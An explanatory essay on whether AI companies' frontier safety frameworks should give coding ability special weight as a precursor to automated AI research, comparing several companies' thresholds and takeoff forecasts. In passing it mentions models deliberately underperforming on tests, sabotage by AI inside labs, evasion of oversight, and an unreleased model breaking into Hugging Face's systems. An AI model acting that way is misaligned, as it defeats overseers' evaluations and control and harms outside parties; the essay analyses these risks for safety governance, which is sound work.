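# Should dangerous-capability thresholds give software engineering ability special weight?

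## Safety thresholds, AI research and the meaning of "special weight"

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models to safeguards. The company describes in advance which capabilities would pose a severe risk, tests its models for them, and calls for tighter security, closer monitoring or restricted access once a model has them. Help with making biological weapons is the standard example. Many companies also list automated AI research, meaning models that do the work people now do to build better models. Much of that work is programming, so some argue that software engineering ability is the main step towards automating it and should get special weight in the frameworks. Others answer that the real limits on research are judgement about what to try and the computing power to try it.

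METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with a framework, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. California law now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. One company's choice about what counts as a threshold can therefore affect many others.

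A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The matching safeguards include automatic filters on what the model will discuss, access controls, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. Companies differ in how firmly they bind themselves. OpenAI commits in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

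Nobody can test directly whether a model would cause a biological attack, so testers use indirect methods. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a common one called the bottleneck assessment. Experts identify a skill that a novice would need to cause the harm but probably lacks, such as competence in a wet laboratory, and testers check whether the model can supply it. If it cannot, the risk stays low however much biology the model knows. If it can, the developer may add precautionary safeguards or move on to a more realistic simulation of the whole attack. Much of the argument about coding is over whether programming is a similar bottleneck in AI research.

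### Why AI research is on the list

AI R&D is the research and engineering work by which people, and increasingly AI systems, improve AI. Unlike the threshold for biological weapons, a threshold for automating AI R&D covers work that injures no one directly, such as tuning another model's training. Anthropic reasons that the danger is speed, because automated AI R&D could by itself accelerate AI progress until all the other threats on its list "develop very quickly".

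Suppose a company expects to have a model that could guide a novice to a biological weapon in two years, and needs eighteen months to build and test its filters. It has six months to spare. If automated research shortens the two years to one, the filters will be six months late, even though nobody has learned anything new about biology. The same holds for any safeguard that takes people a fixed time to build.

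When Anthropic added AI R&D to its policy in October 2024, it gave the further reason that the ability might be an early sign that models could soon automate research in other fields. Its current threshold covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. The company tests only AI R&D for now, because that field probably suits the models' present strengths and is easier to assess.

Faster research could also help protective work such as alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives automated alignment work as one reason for building an automated researcher. OpenAI adds that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace, and that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. Fortune (2026) reported the same worry among many safety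 experts. Automation would be much less alarming if it sped up protective work as much as everything else, but no company has shown that it can count on that.

### What AI research consists of

"AI research" is too broad a label to test. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks. The paper groups its tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. An invented project illustrates each phase.

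Research taste is the skill of judging which questions, ideas and results are worth pursuing. Suppose a team has twenty ideas for making a small language model better at mathematics, but only enough computing power to test three. Someone has to use research taste to choose among them. They might choose to test deleting near-identical documents from the training data, because earlier models seemed to memorise repeated worked examples without learning the method.

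Next the team needs experiment design, the ability to choose a test, including its controls and scale, that can settle a research question. Deleting duplicates also shrinks the dataset, so comparing the new model with the old one would not show which change caused any difference. The team therefore plans a control, a third model trained on the original data with the same number of documents deleted at random. It also has to decide how large the models should be and how many times to repeat each run to distinguish a real effect from chance.

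In the *build* phase, an engineer writes a program to find near-duplicates among millions of documents, fits it into the company's existing data-processing code and fixes whatever breaks. This takes software engineering ability, which is skill at writing, changing, debugging and running code in real codebases. The engineer then changes the training program so that hundreds of chips read the filtered data correctly. This takes machine-learning engineering, which is software engineering applied to training, testing and serving AI models. The *run* phase needs much more of it, because when a chip fails overnight or the model's error rate jumps halfway through, somebody has to find the cause and restart the run without spoiling the comparison.

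The team must then *analyse* the scores. The filtered model beats the original by three points. The control beats the original by two, perhaps because the model saw each remaining document more often, so the duplicates account for only one point. This interpretation again draws on experiment design. Whether one point justifies a far more expensive trial is another question of taste. Finally, the researchers *communicate* the findings to the people planning the next large model.

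Engineering is the middle part of this project and may well take up most of the hours. OpenAI sorted the output of its internal coding agents by Epoch AI's phases and found that code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. By August every category had grown, with notable rises in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. These figures are based on the amount of text, so they are a poor guide to how much each phase matters, since a decision that redirects a month of work can fit in one line. OpenAI itself points out that a failure at any step can hold up the entire process.

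Engineering ability also varies by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's later estimates that agents succeeded without human help at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. Both are machine-learning engineering, so a framework that gave weight to "coding" would first have to specify which coding tasks it meant.

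### Four things "special weight" could mean

Someone who wants coding ability to count for more in a safety framework could be asking for any of these rules.

- A safeguard trigger: the company fixes a level of coding ability, and a model that reaches it calls for stronger safeguards, whatever its other research skills. Microsoft comes close to this, since expert-level work on the vast majority of coding tasks is one route to its "High" level of autonomy.
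- An early-warning trigger: a lower, easily measured level of coding ability starts closer testing or preparation, but not the full safeguards.
- A rule-out test: the company takes weak coding as proof that a model cannot automate AI research, and spares itself the slower and costlier tests.
- A testing priority: coding gets a larger share of the testing effort than other research skills do, with no fixed consequence attached to the score.

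The early-warning trigger has a precedent in Anthropic's threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive on their own. In 2024 Anthropic decided that these abilities, at the levels it had first set, did not justify stronger safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. In its current policy, Anthropic also suggests a compromise for automated R&D, in which earlier or more easily measured thresholds would trigger milder versions of the safeguards. A coding level used in that way would fall between a safeguard trigger and an early-warning trigger.

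The rules give different results for a model that is excellent at coding but poor at choosing experiments. On the duplicates project, such a model would write the filter in an hour and keep every run going, but it would leave out the control and report a three-point gain.

Agents much like this existed in 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra credit for chips. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets, presented negative results from underpowered experiments as substantive findings,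 and dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and stronger models have come out since. Still, a repeat of one case with another company's model had nearly all the same problems, and *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a broader evaluation of research agents, also found that they could apply practical approaches but that genuine innovation was rare.

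If the coding score triggers safeguards, the company applies its strongest protections to this model, even though it could not run a research programme. Those protections cost money, cause delay and restrict the company's own staff. If the same score is instead an early warning, testers examine the model's other research skills. They notice the missing control, hold back the full safeguards, and look again when the next model arrives.

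The rule-out test can clear a model that codes badly, but this model codes well, so the test is inconclusive and the company needs other evidence. Failure to clear the model does not show that the model can automate research.

The effect of giving software engineering priority in testing depends on which other tests remain. If testers spend four days out of five on programming tasks, they will get many near-perfect scores and have one day left to spot the bad experiments.

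### Necessary, sufficient and earlier

Each rule relies on a different claim about how coding relates to automated research, and people often treat evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

The rule-out test treats a weak coding score as evidence that a system cannot automate AI research. This inference works only if coding ability is necessary for that automation. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* supports that assumption for present methods. The researchers it interviewed described forming hypotheses as quick and implementation as slow, and regarded both as crucial. But even if full automation requires coding ability, a large speed-up may not. A model with superb research taste but poor coding ability could advise human engineers or pass its plans to a model that programs well, so tests should cover the whole system a company would use.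 Epoch AI also acknowledges that future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of today's tasks would miss. Finally, a low score is informative only if it reflects low ability, and the Frontier Model Forum warns testers to check for models that underperform on purpose.

Even so, the rule-out test is most useful for models that nobody is much worried about. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D threshold then in force, but that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Once agents can do all the engineering in a research project, evaluators can no longer cite weak coding as a reason not to worry. The test may still clear smaller and older models with little effort.

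A safeguard trigger, taken strictly, requires a high enough level of coding ability to be *sufficient* for automating AI research. A system that codes superbly but chooses poor experiments is a counterexample, at least if automation means replacing the researchers. Anthropic's threshold, however, can be met either by a model able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, or by AI being the likely cause of a doubling in the pace of AI progress, even if people still choose the experiments. In the second case, coding ability combined with human taste might suffice if faster coding speeds up research as a whole by enough. The case for a safeguard trigger depends heavily on whether it does, which is an empirical question. A company could also defend the trigger as a precaution by arguing that the other skills will follow soon and that safeguards take a long time to build. It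 would then be relying on a claim about timing and accepting some false alarms.

For coding ability to work as an early warning, models must reach the chosen coding level before they can automate research, and the gap must be longer than the months a company needs to run the closer tests and prepare its safeguards. If coding ability is necessary for automated research, it cannot come later, but both could arrive with the same model. An ability can also come first without being necessary. Computers mastered chess decades ago, but no one proposes chess as a warning of automated research, because the gap was enormous and a good chess program can do nothing else. A good trigger comes before the danger by a fairly steady interval. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering but lacked the research judgement, which is evidence that coding ability comes first but not of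 how long the gap is.

Giving coding tests priority requires that a company learn more about the risk from an hour spent on them than from an hour spent on anything else, but it doesn't require any of these three claims in full. That was plausible while models still failed at ordinary programming and a new score could surprise people. It becomes less plausible as scores approach the maximum and the uncertainty shifts to experiment design and research taste, which are harder to grade. Coding is among the easiest parts of AI research to measure, and Epoch AI calls the corresponding mistake in forecasting "streetlighting", after the habit of searching where the light is best.

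## How existing safety frameworks treat coding ability

Two companies wrote coding tests into their safety frameworks in 2024, both as early warnings. The largest developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have since moved away from thresholds based on programming skill. They now mainly ask whether AI could replace their researchers or whether AI progress as a whole has sped up.

Six of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 list automated AI research among the dangers they cover. They belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming. Meta instead regards automated AI research as something that could make a model better at other dangerous tasks, and allows for it when testing for those.

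### Coding levels that start further testing

Magic's *AGI Readiness Policy* of 2024 has the clearest coding trigger. The company tracked its models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems. If a model scored above 50% at the end of a training run, Magic would set up a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards before developing the model much further or releasing it. The best public models scored slightly below 50% in mid-2024, so a model that passed the threshold might be one of the most capable in the world.

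According to METR, Magic's policy covers hacking, automated AI research, self-replication and potentially biological weapons. The policy used a score on LiveCodeBench, a contest programming benchmark, only to decide when to begin the other tests. The score doesn't measure how much a model knows about viruses, for example. Magic seems to have chosen it as a sign of general ability, reasoning that a model this good at programming might be dangerous in other ways too. The policy has a separate and much higher bar for AI research itself.

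Anthropic's checkpoint for models that might survive on their own was a similar rule. In the company's first policy, of September 2023, that ability triggered safeguards, and one measure of it was a set of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024, much the same level of skill became an early warning. A model would reach the new checkpoint if it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks of that length. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold partly to have something in place while it worked out what the threats were.

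In 2025, Anthropic tested for the checkpoint with the harder problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from open-source software. It checked whether a model could solve more than half of them on average. Claude Opus 4, released that May, did not.

In a review of its policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best work, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated a model's abilities was low, and it began tracking such gaps.

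### Weak coding as evidence of safety

The October 2024 revision also changed how Anthropic decided that a model was below a threshold. The company now had to make a positive case that the model was far enough from danger, instead of running tests fixed in advance. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be far too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Weak programming is obvious evidence for such a case, so a coding test could be used to rule out that a model had reached a threshold, even without a formal rule.

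METR made the most explicit argument of this kind, based on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR estimates time horizons mostly from software tasks. In an evaluation published in August 2025, it estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about two hours and 17 minutes.

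METR assessed whether GPT-5 could make AI researchers more than ten times as productive, one of the dangers it considered. Research projects last weeks or months, so such a system would have to handle long tasks. One threshold for serious concern was a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours. GPT-5's was less than a fifteenth of that, which left room for considerable measurement error and some further progress. METR concluded that the model was very unlikely to pose this danger.

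METR treated the 40-hour level only as a reason to investigate further. As models improve, a measurement that evaluators once used to judge them safe becomes an early warning.

### Coding as a route to stronger safeguards

Microsoft's framework gives a model a "High" rating for expert-level coding alone, under a wider category called advanced autonomy, which includes AI research. A model can also reach High by doing varied tasks that would take a person several days and recovering from complex errors. It reaches "Critical" if it can automate all AI R&D at a fraction of the cost of human labour. The model from the duplicates project, which wrote excellent code but left out the control, would probably be High and certainly not Critical.

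Microsoft describes these levels in words and sets no benchmark score. According to the passages METR quotes, the company wants room for judgement while the assessment of frontier risks is still new. The assessor must therefore decide what "the vast majority of coding tasks" includes.

OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement comes close to a coding trigger, though it doesn't mention code. A model reaches it when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers had in 2024. Such an assistant builds and runs what the researcher asks for, while the researcher can still choose the question and add a missing experimental control. A model with excellent engineering skills and mediocre judgement could therefore qualify. However, the threshold depends on the model's effect on OpenAI's researchers,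 which a coding benchmark does not measure directly.

At the High level for AI self-improvement, OpenAI requires only stronger security controls. Its High level for cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI presents the self-improvement level partly as a deadline for making significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that it will need at the next level. Reaching High suggests that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate.

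The testing procedure in OpenAI's framework favours coding, although no rule gives it priority. Every covered model first goes through automated "scalable evaluations", which measure indirect signs of ability. Each evaluation has a set score at which the model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group can then ask for "deep dives", such as probing by experts or tests by an outside organisation. Coding suits the first stage because computers can grade it. If the scores stay low, the group may decide that the model is below the threshold without asking for deep dives.

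### From coding to replacing researchers

In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI R&D threshold in two. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It reached AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Junior researchers spend much of the day programming, so better coding brought a model closer to AI R&D-4. Coding alone was not enough, because the job also includes tasks such as noticing that an experiment lacks a control.

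Once a model passed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from the model pursuing its own aims and explain how it had reduced them. The main worry was sabotage by AI working inside the company, more than theft of the model. As it became harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic stopped relying on that judgement alone. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not that model had crossed the threshold.

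In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced both levels with a single threshold for automated R&D, set at the point where a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought. Doubling the pace of progress is harder, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. The current wording dates from version 3.4, of July 2026.

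The table shows that wording alongside the other five companies' highest AI research thresholds. Google DeepMind's thresholds come from its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and those of Microsoft, Amazon and Magic come from METR's comparison.

| Company | Replacing people | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost | AI progress runs at double its earlier pace, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automated research or engineering |
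| OpenAI, April 2025 ("Critical") | An agent outperforms human research scientists | For several months, each generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly equal cost | Google has used a model to speed up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past |
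| Microsoft ("Critical") | A model can automate the whole of AI R&D for a fraction of the labour cost | The automation greatly accelerates AI R&D |
| Amazon | AI can replace human researchers and fully automate the making of frontier models that pose severe risks | No separate test |
| Magic, 2024 | A model can replace senior machine-learning researchers | A model dramatically accelerates growth in effective compute |

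None of these thresholds includes a coding score or programming task length, although faster engineering alone could cause the doubling that Anthropic describes.

In July 2026, Anthropic added the condition that the doubling must also make even greater acceleration likely if the trend continues. Suppose AI tools triple the output of a company's researchers, but a shortage of new chips cancels out the gain. Progress would be far faster than it would have been without AI but no faster than before, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace may continue, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

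A model that crosses Anthropic's threshold counts as "highly capable", which affects several of the company's other commitments. If the public risk report on such a model leaves out important information, outside experts must review the full version. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Its recommendations for the whole industry go further, and include protection against theft by the most capable state-backed groups and controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass.

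One of Anthropic's rules requires its regular risk reports to cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, regardless of how the model scored on capability tests.

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, included self-improvement in a broad category called "Model Autonomy", along with self-replication and acting for long periods without direction. In April 2025, OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category because it considered a rapid and hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities a distinct danger that needed different tests. It kept the other two only as subjects for research, since it had not yet worked out in enough detail how they would cause harm.

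At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It calls the superhuman research scientist a "leading" indicator and the fivefold speed-up a "lagging" one, so it could in principle act before progress accelerates. But the leading indicator is vague. Models already beat people at some narrow research tasks, and *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post from May 2026, argues that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling such models from a superhuman scientist. The post also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, while biology and cybersecurity each had at least two.

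In the second version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended particularly high security for its machine-learning R&D levels. The current framework uses a security scale from 1 to 5 devised by RAND, an American research organisation. Google DeepMind recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated progress and level 4 for one that can replace a research team. It recommends the lower level in the first case because it expects the acceleration to come from several models built into a company's working methods, so a thief who stole one model would get only part of the benefit.

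Google DeepMind requires safety approval before releasing such a model or putting it to high-risk use inside the company. Unlike OpenAI at its Critical level, it does not require approval before developing the model further.

### What European and Californian rules require

The EU's Code of Practice leaves the choice of test to companies, but requires them to base their risk tiers on what a model can do. They may add other measures, such as how it tends to behave. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so a company whose only tier was a level of coding ability would have to add a higher one once its model reached that level.

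The code has no separate heading for automated AI research. It places self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI systems under loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets the European and Californian rules, likewise has tiers for loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction, but none named for self-improvement. Self-improvement remains a category in the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach.

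California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing certain things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Faster AI research counts under this definition only if it helps cause such an incident, so a developer's safety framework could comply with the law without a coding threshold.

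### Why companies moved away from coding levels

The earliest reason, behind Anthropic's October 2024 checkpoint, was that a model's ability to work alone for a few hours worried the company less than it had expected.

Anthropic and OpenAI also came to describe the danger more precisely. If the worry is that AI progress will outrun safeguards, a company can observe the pace of progress directly, so it has better evidence on this risk than on most others. People who test models for biological weapons risk have to allow for attackers who might work harder than they do to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind observes that AI research is different, because it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into accelerating that research than Google does. Alongside formal tests, it may therefore use its own progress as evidence, which no company can do for a biological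 attack.

A third reason concerns incentives. Anthropic's early policy, as GovAI recounts, committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite, describes the effect. Staff generally understood AI R&D-5 to require protection against state-backed hackers, and the employee saw no way to achieve that in time without something close to a pause. Announcing that a model had crossed that threshold could have been extremely damaging to the company, so there was enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. The employee does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

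The same essay argues that capability tests had proved less informative than the inventors of these policies had hoped. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its protections against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Ruling out AI R&D-4 had similarly become a matter of judgement. In Version 3.0, Anthropic responded by weakening the link between crossing a threshold and pausing. It could instead have used a more exact test, such as a coding score, but by then a high score no longer settled whether a model could do a researcher's job.

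These changes have made the thresholds harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with access to a model can run LiveCodeBench on it, but only Anthropic can say whether AI could replace its whole research staff, and only OpenAI knows how much help its researchers had in 2024. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, makes the similar criticism that the company's framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

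Much can depend on a company's judgement of its own models, as events in August 2026 showed. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in an unreleased model, Astra. One way a model can reach that level is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected software without human help, which is largely a programming skill. So advanced coding ability first raised concerns about OpenAI's strictest level through hacking rather than self-improvement. Meanwhile, another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

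OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Most of the document dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the meantime, the company required closer monitoring of every model at least as capable as one called Sol during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required. Comparing a model with an earlier one is another kind of trigger that is easy to apply, and it doesn't involve a coding score.

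Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of its framework, in February 2026, that earlier and simpler thresholds may be sensible for automated R&D, but by July it had still not gone beyond that remark. In April, Google DeepMind added lower thresholds, called "tracked capability levels", for significant risks that might appear before a model reaches its main levels. Its machine-learning R&D and misalignment category has one such level, which measures whether a model understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight, not how well it can program.

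## The argument that coding is the key precursor to automated AI research

The largest developers' thresholds no longer rest on coding ability. The argument for watching it anyway is that models will be able to code before they can replace researchers, and once they can replace researchers, a company may have little time left to prepare. The full argument has six premises. "Special weight" could mean any of four rules, which do not all depend on the same premises.

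1. Automated AI research would be a severe hazard. All four rules need this, since otherwise there is nothing to guard against.
2. Coding is a large and indispensable part of AI research. The rule-out test needs it to be indispensable. A safeguard trigger needs it to be large, or faster coding would hardly matter.
3. Faster coding makes research as a whole much faster. Only a safeguard trigger needs this, and mainly if the company wants to act while people still choose the experiments.
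4. The remaining research skills follow soon, or their absence does not hold research back. Either will do for a safeguard trigger. An early-warning trigger needs the other skills to follow after a useful gap.
5. A shortage of computing power does not cancel the gain. A safeguard trigger needs this. An early-warning trigger can tolerate some doubt, because testers can examine the company's computing power after the alarm.
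6. Testers can measure coding ability early and reliably. An early-warning trigger needs both. A safeguard trigger and a rule-out test mainly need reliability, and a testing priority needs coding tests to be more informative, hour for hour, than other tests.

Therefore, coding deserves special weight. A safeguard trigger relies on all six premises in some form, so it is the easiest rule to refute. The rule-out test requires only that the hazard is real, that coding is indispensable and that a reliable test exists, so it would still hold if faster coding were shown to barely speed up research.

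### The milestones of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most detailed version of the argument in April 2025 as a scenario called *AI 2027*. It follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, whose models take over its coding and then its research, and are far beyond human ability within a year. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the reasoning behind the one-year timeline.

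They divide research on AI software into choosing experiments, which includes interpreting the results, and carrying them out. They expect AI to master carrying them out first, because examples of code are plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works, whereas it is much harder to tell whether an idea was worth pursuing. Their forecast has four milestones. The speed-up at each is the number of weeks people would need, without AI's help, to match the progress in algorithms that the company makes in one week with it, assuming neither side gets significantly more computing power.

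| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up | Time to the next milestone if people worked alone (median) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's coding work in AI research, much faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 years, but a 15% chance of no gap at all | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of the best researcher's work, much faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
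| Superintelligent AI researcher | Outdoes the best researcher by twice the margin by which that person outdoes the company's median researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Outdoes the best professionals by a similar margin at every cognitive task | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

To have a superhuman coder, an AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best programmer. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster but research as a whole only about five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

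Most of the fivefold gain comes from better use of the company's chips. A company now divides them among several teams, because a single team would leave them idle or use them for something unimportant while it wrote its next program. If writing code took almost no time, the company could give every chip to its most promising project and start each experiment as soon as the last one ended. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They add a factor of 1.2 to 2 for finding ways to run smaller experiments, and another of 1.2 to 2 for wasting less computing power. On the duplicates project, for example, agents could check the filter for bugs before the run, watch all three models train overnight and stop as soon as the outcome was clear. More elaborate experiments add a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, which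 might reduce the total by up to a fifth. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply these guesses to get 5.8, which they round down to 5.

The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this too high and used surveys instead. They started with staff who work 30 times as fast but have only a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour's worth of work. From informal polls, they estimated that this shortage would cut the pace to 22% of that, a speed-up of about 7. Having 30 times as many workers triples the speed-up, and making everyone as good as the best researcher multiplies it by 2.5. After a deduction for lack of diversity, the result is about 26. One of the polls had six respondents, and the figure for the best researchers came from eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The forecast calls the fivefold figure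 "just a guess", and it should be treated as one, because the method behind it gave far too high a figure for the next milestone.

The strongest version of the premise that other skills soon follow coding is the estimate that people would need only four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, since a great engineer and a great scientist may plan and notice dead ends equally well and differ mainly in what they know. They give a 25% chance that the missing skills require only new training exercises, such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, and a 30% chance that these exercises also need much more computing power. The remaining 30% is for a scientific obstacle, such as a need for methods that learn from far fewer examples. Even then, they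 expect people to need years rather than decades. With AI speeding up the work five times at first and 25 times by the end, the median gap falls to about four months.

With a gap that short, a company that took six months to test a model and strengthen its security would finish after the superhuman researcher had arrived. To get an early warning, it would have to set the trigger well below the level of a superhuman coder.

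### How the forecast has changed

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) revised the median date for a superhuman coder to about three to five years later, mainly because it corrected an error in the original model of progress before that milestone. The original had treated a doubling of research speed as a permanent doubling in the growth of software efficiency, although improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The revision also accounts for the computing power that experiments need, which the earlier timelines model had left out.

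The new model begins with an "automated coder", a weaker milestone at which AI can replace a company's entire coding staff but need not work 30 times as fast. It then tracks coding and research taste separately. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, while faster coding only gets experiments started sooner. The computing power available for experiments limits how many can run. In *50* (2026), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland said that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15 times in the model, so a very fast take-off would probably come mostly from taste. Lifland's median estimate for the time from an automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with a one-in-five chance of more than about ten.

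AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought the dates forward again, moving Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, because coding agents had improved faster than either expected.

These dates depended heavily on how time horizons would grow. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing a single parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project therefore gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding work. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 and assumed an automated coder would correspond to about 20. If the excess over 1 doubles every five months, it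 grows from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Extrapolations from time horizons and from company revenue gave similar dates. That agreement is mildly reassuring, although the forecasters chose the inputs to all three methods and acknowledge that their choices may have favoured their existing views.

The same update forecast a somewhat slower take-off, because a company must train a new model before it benefits from most software improvements. It also put actual progress at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

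Coding has stayed the first milestone through all these changes, which is what an early-warning trigger requires. But the revisions weaken the case for setting a safeguard trigger at full coding automation, because what happens afterwards now depends mostly on how quickly AI acquires research taste.

### When AI research feeds on itself

*AI 2027* relies on a feedback loop in which AI improves the software that makes AI better. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, explains when such a loop accelerates and when it fades. The paper assumes a system that can do every part of AI research and a fixed number of chips, to see what software could achieve alone.

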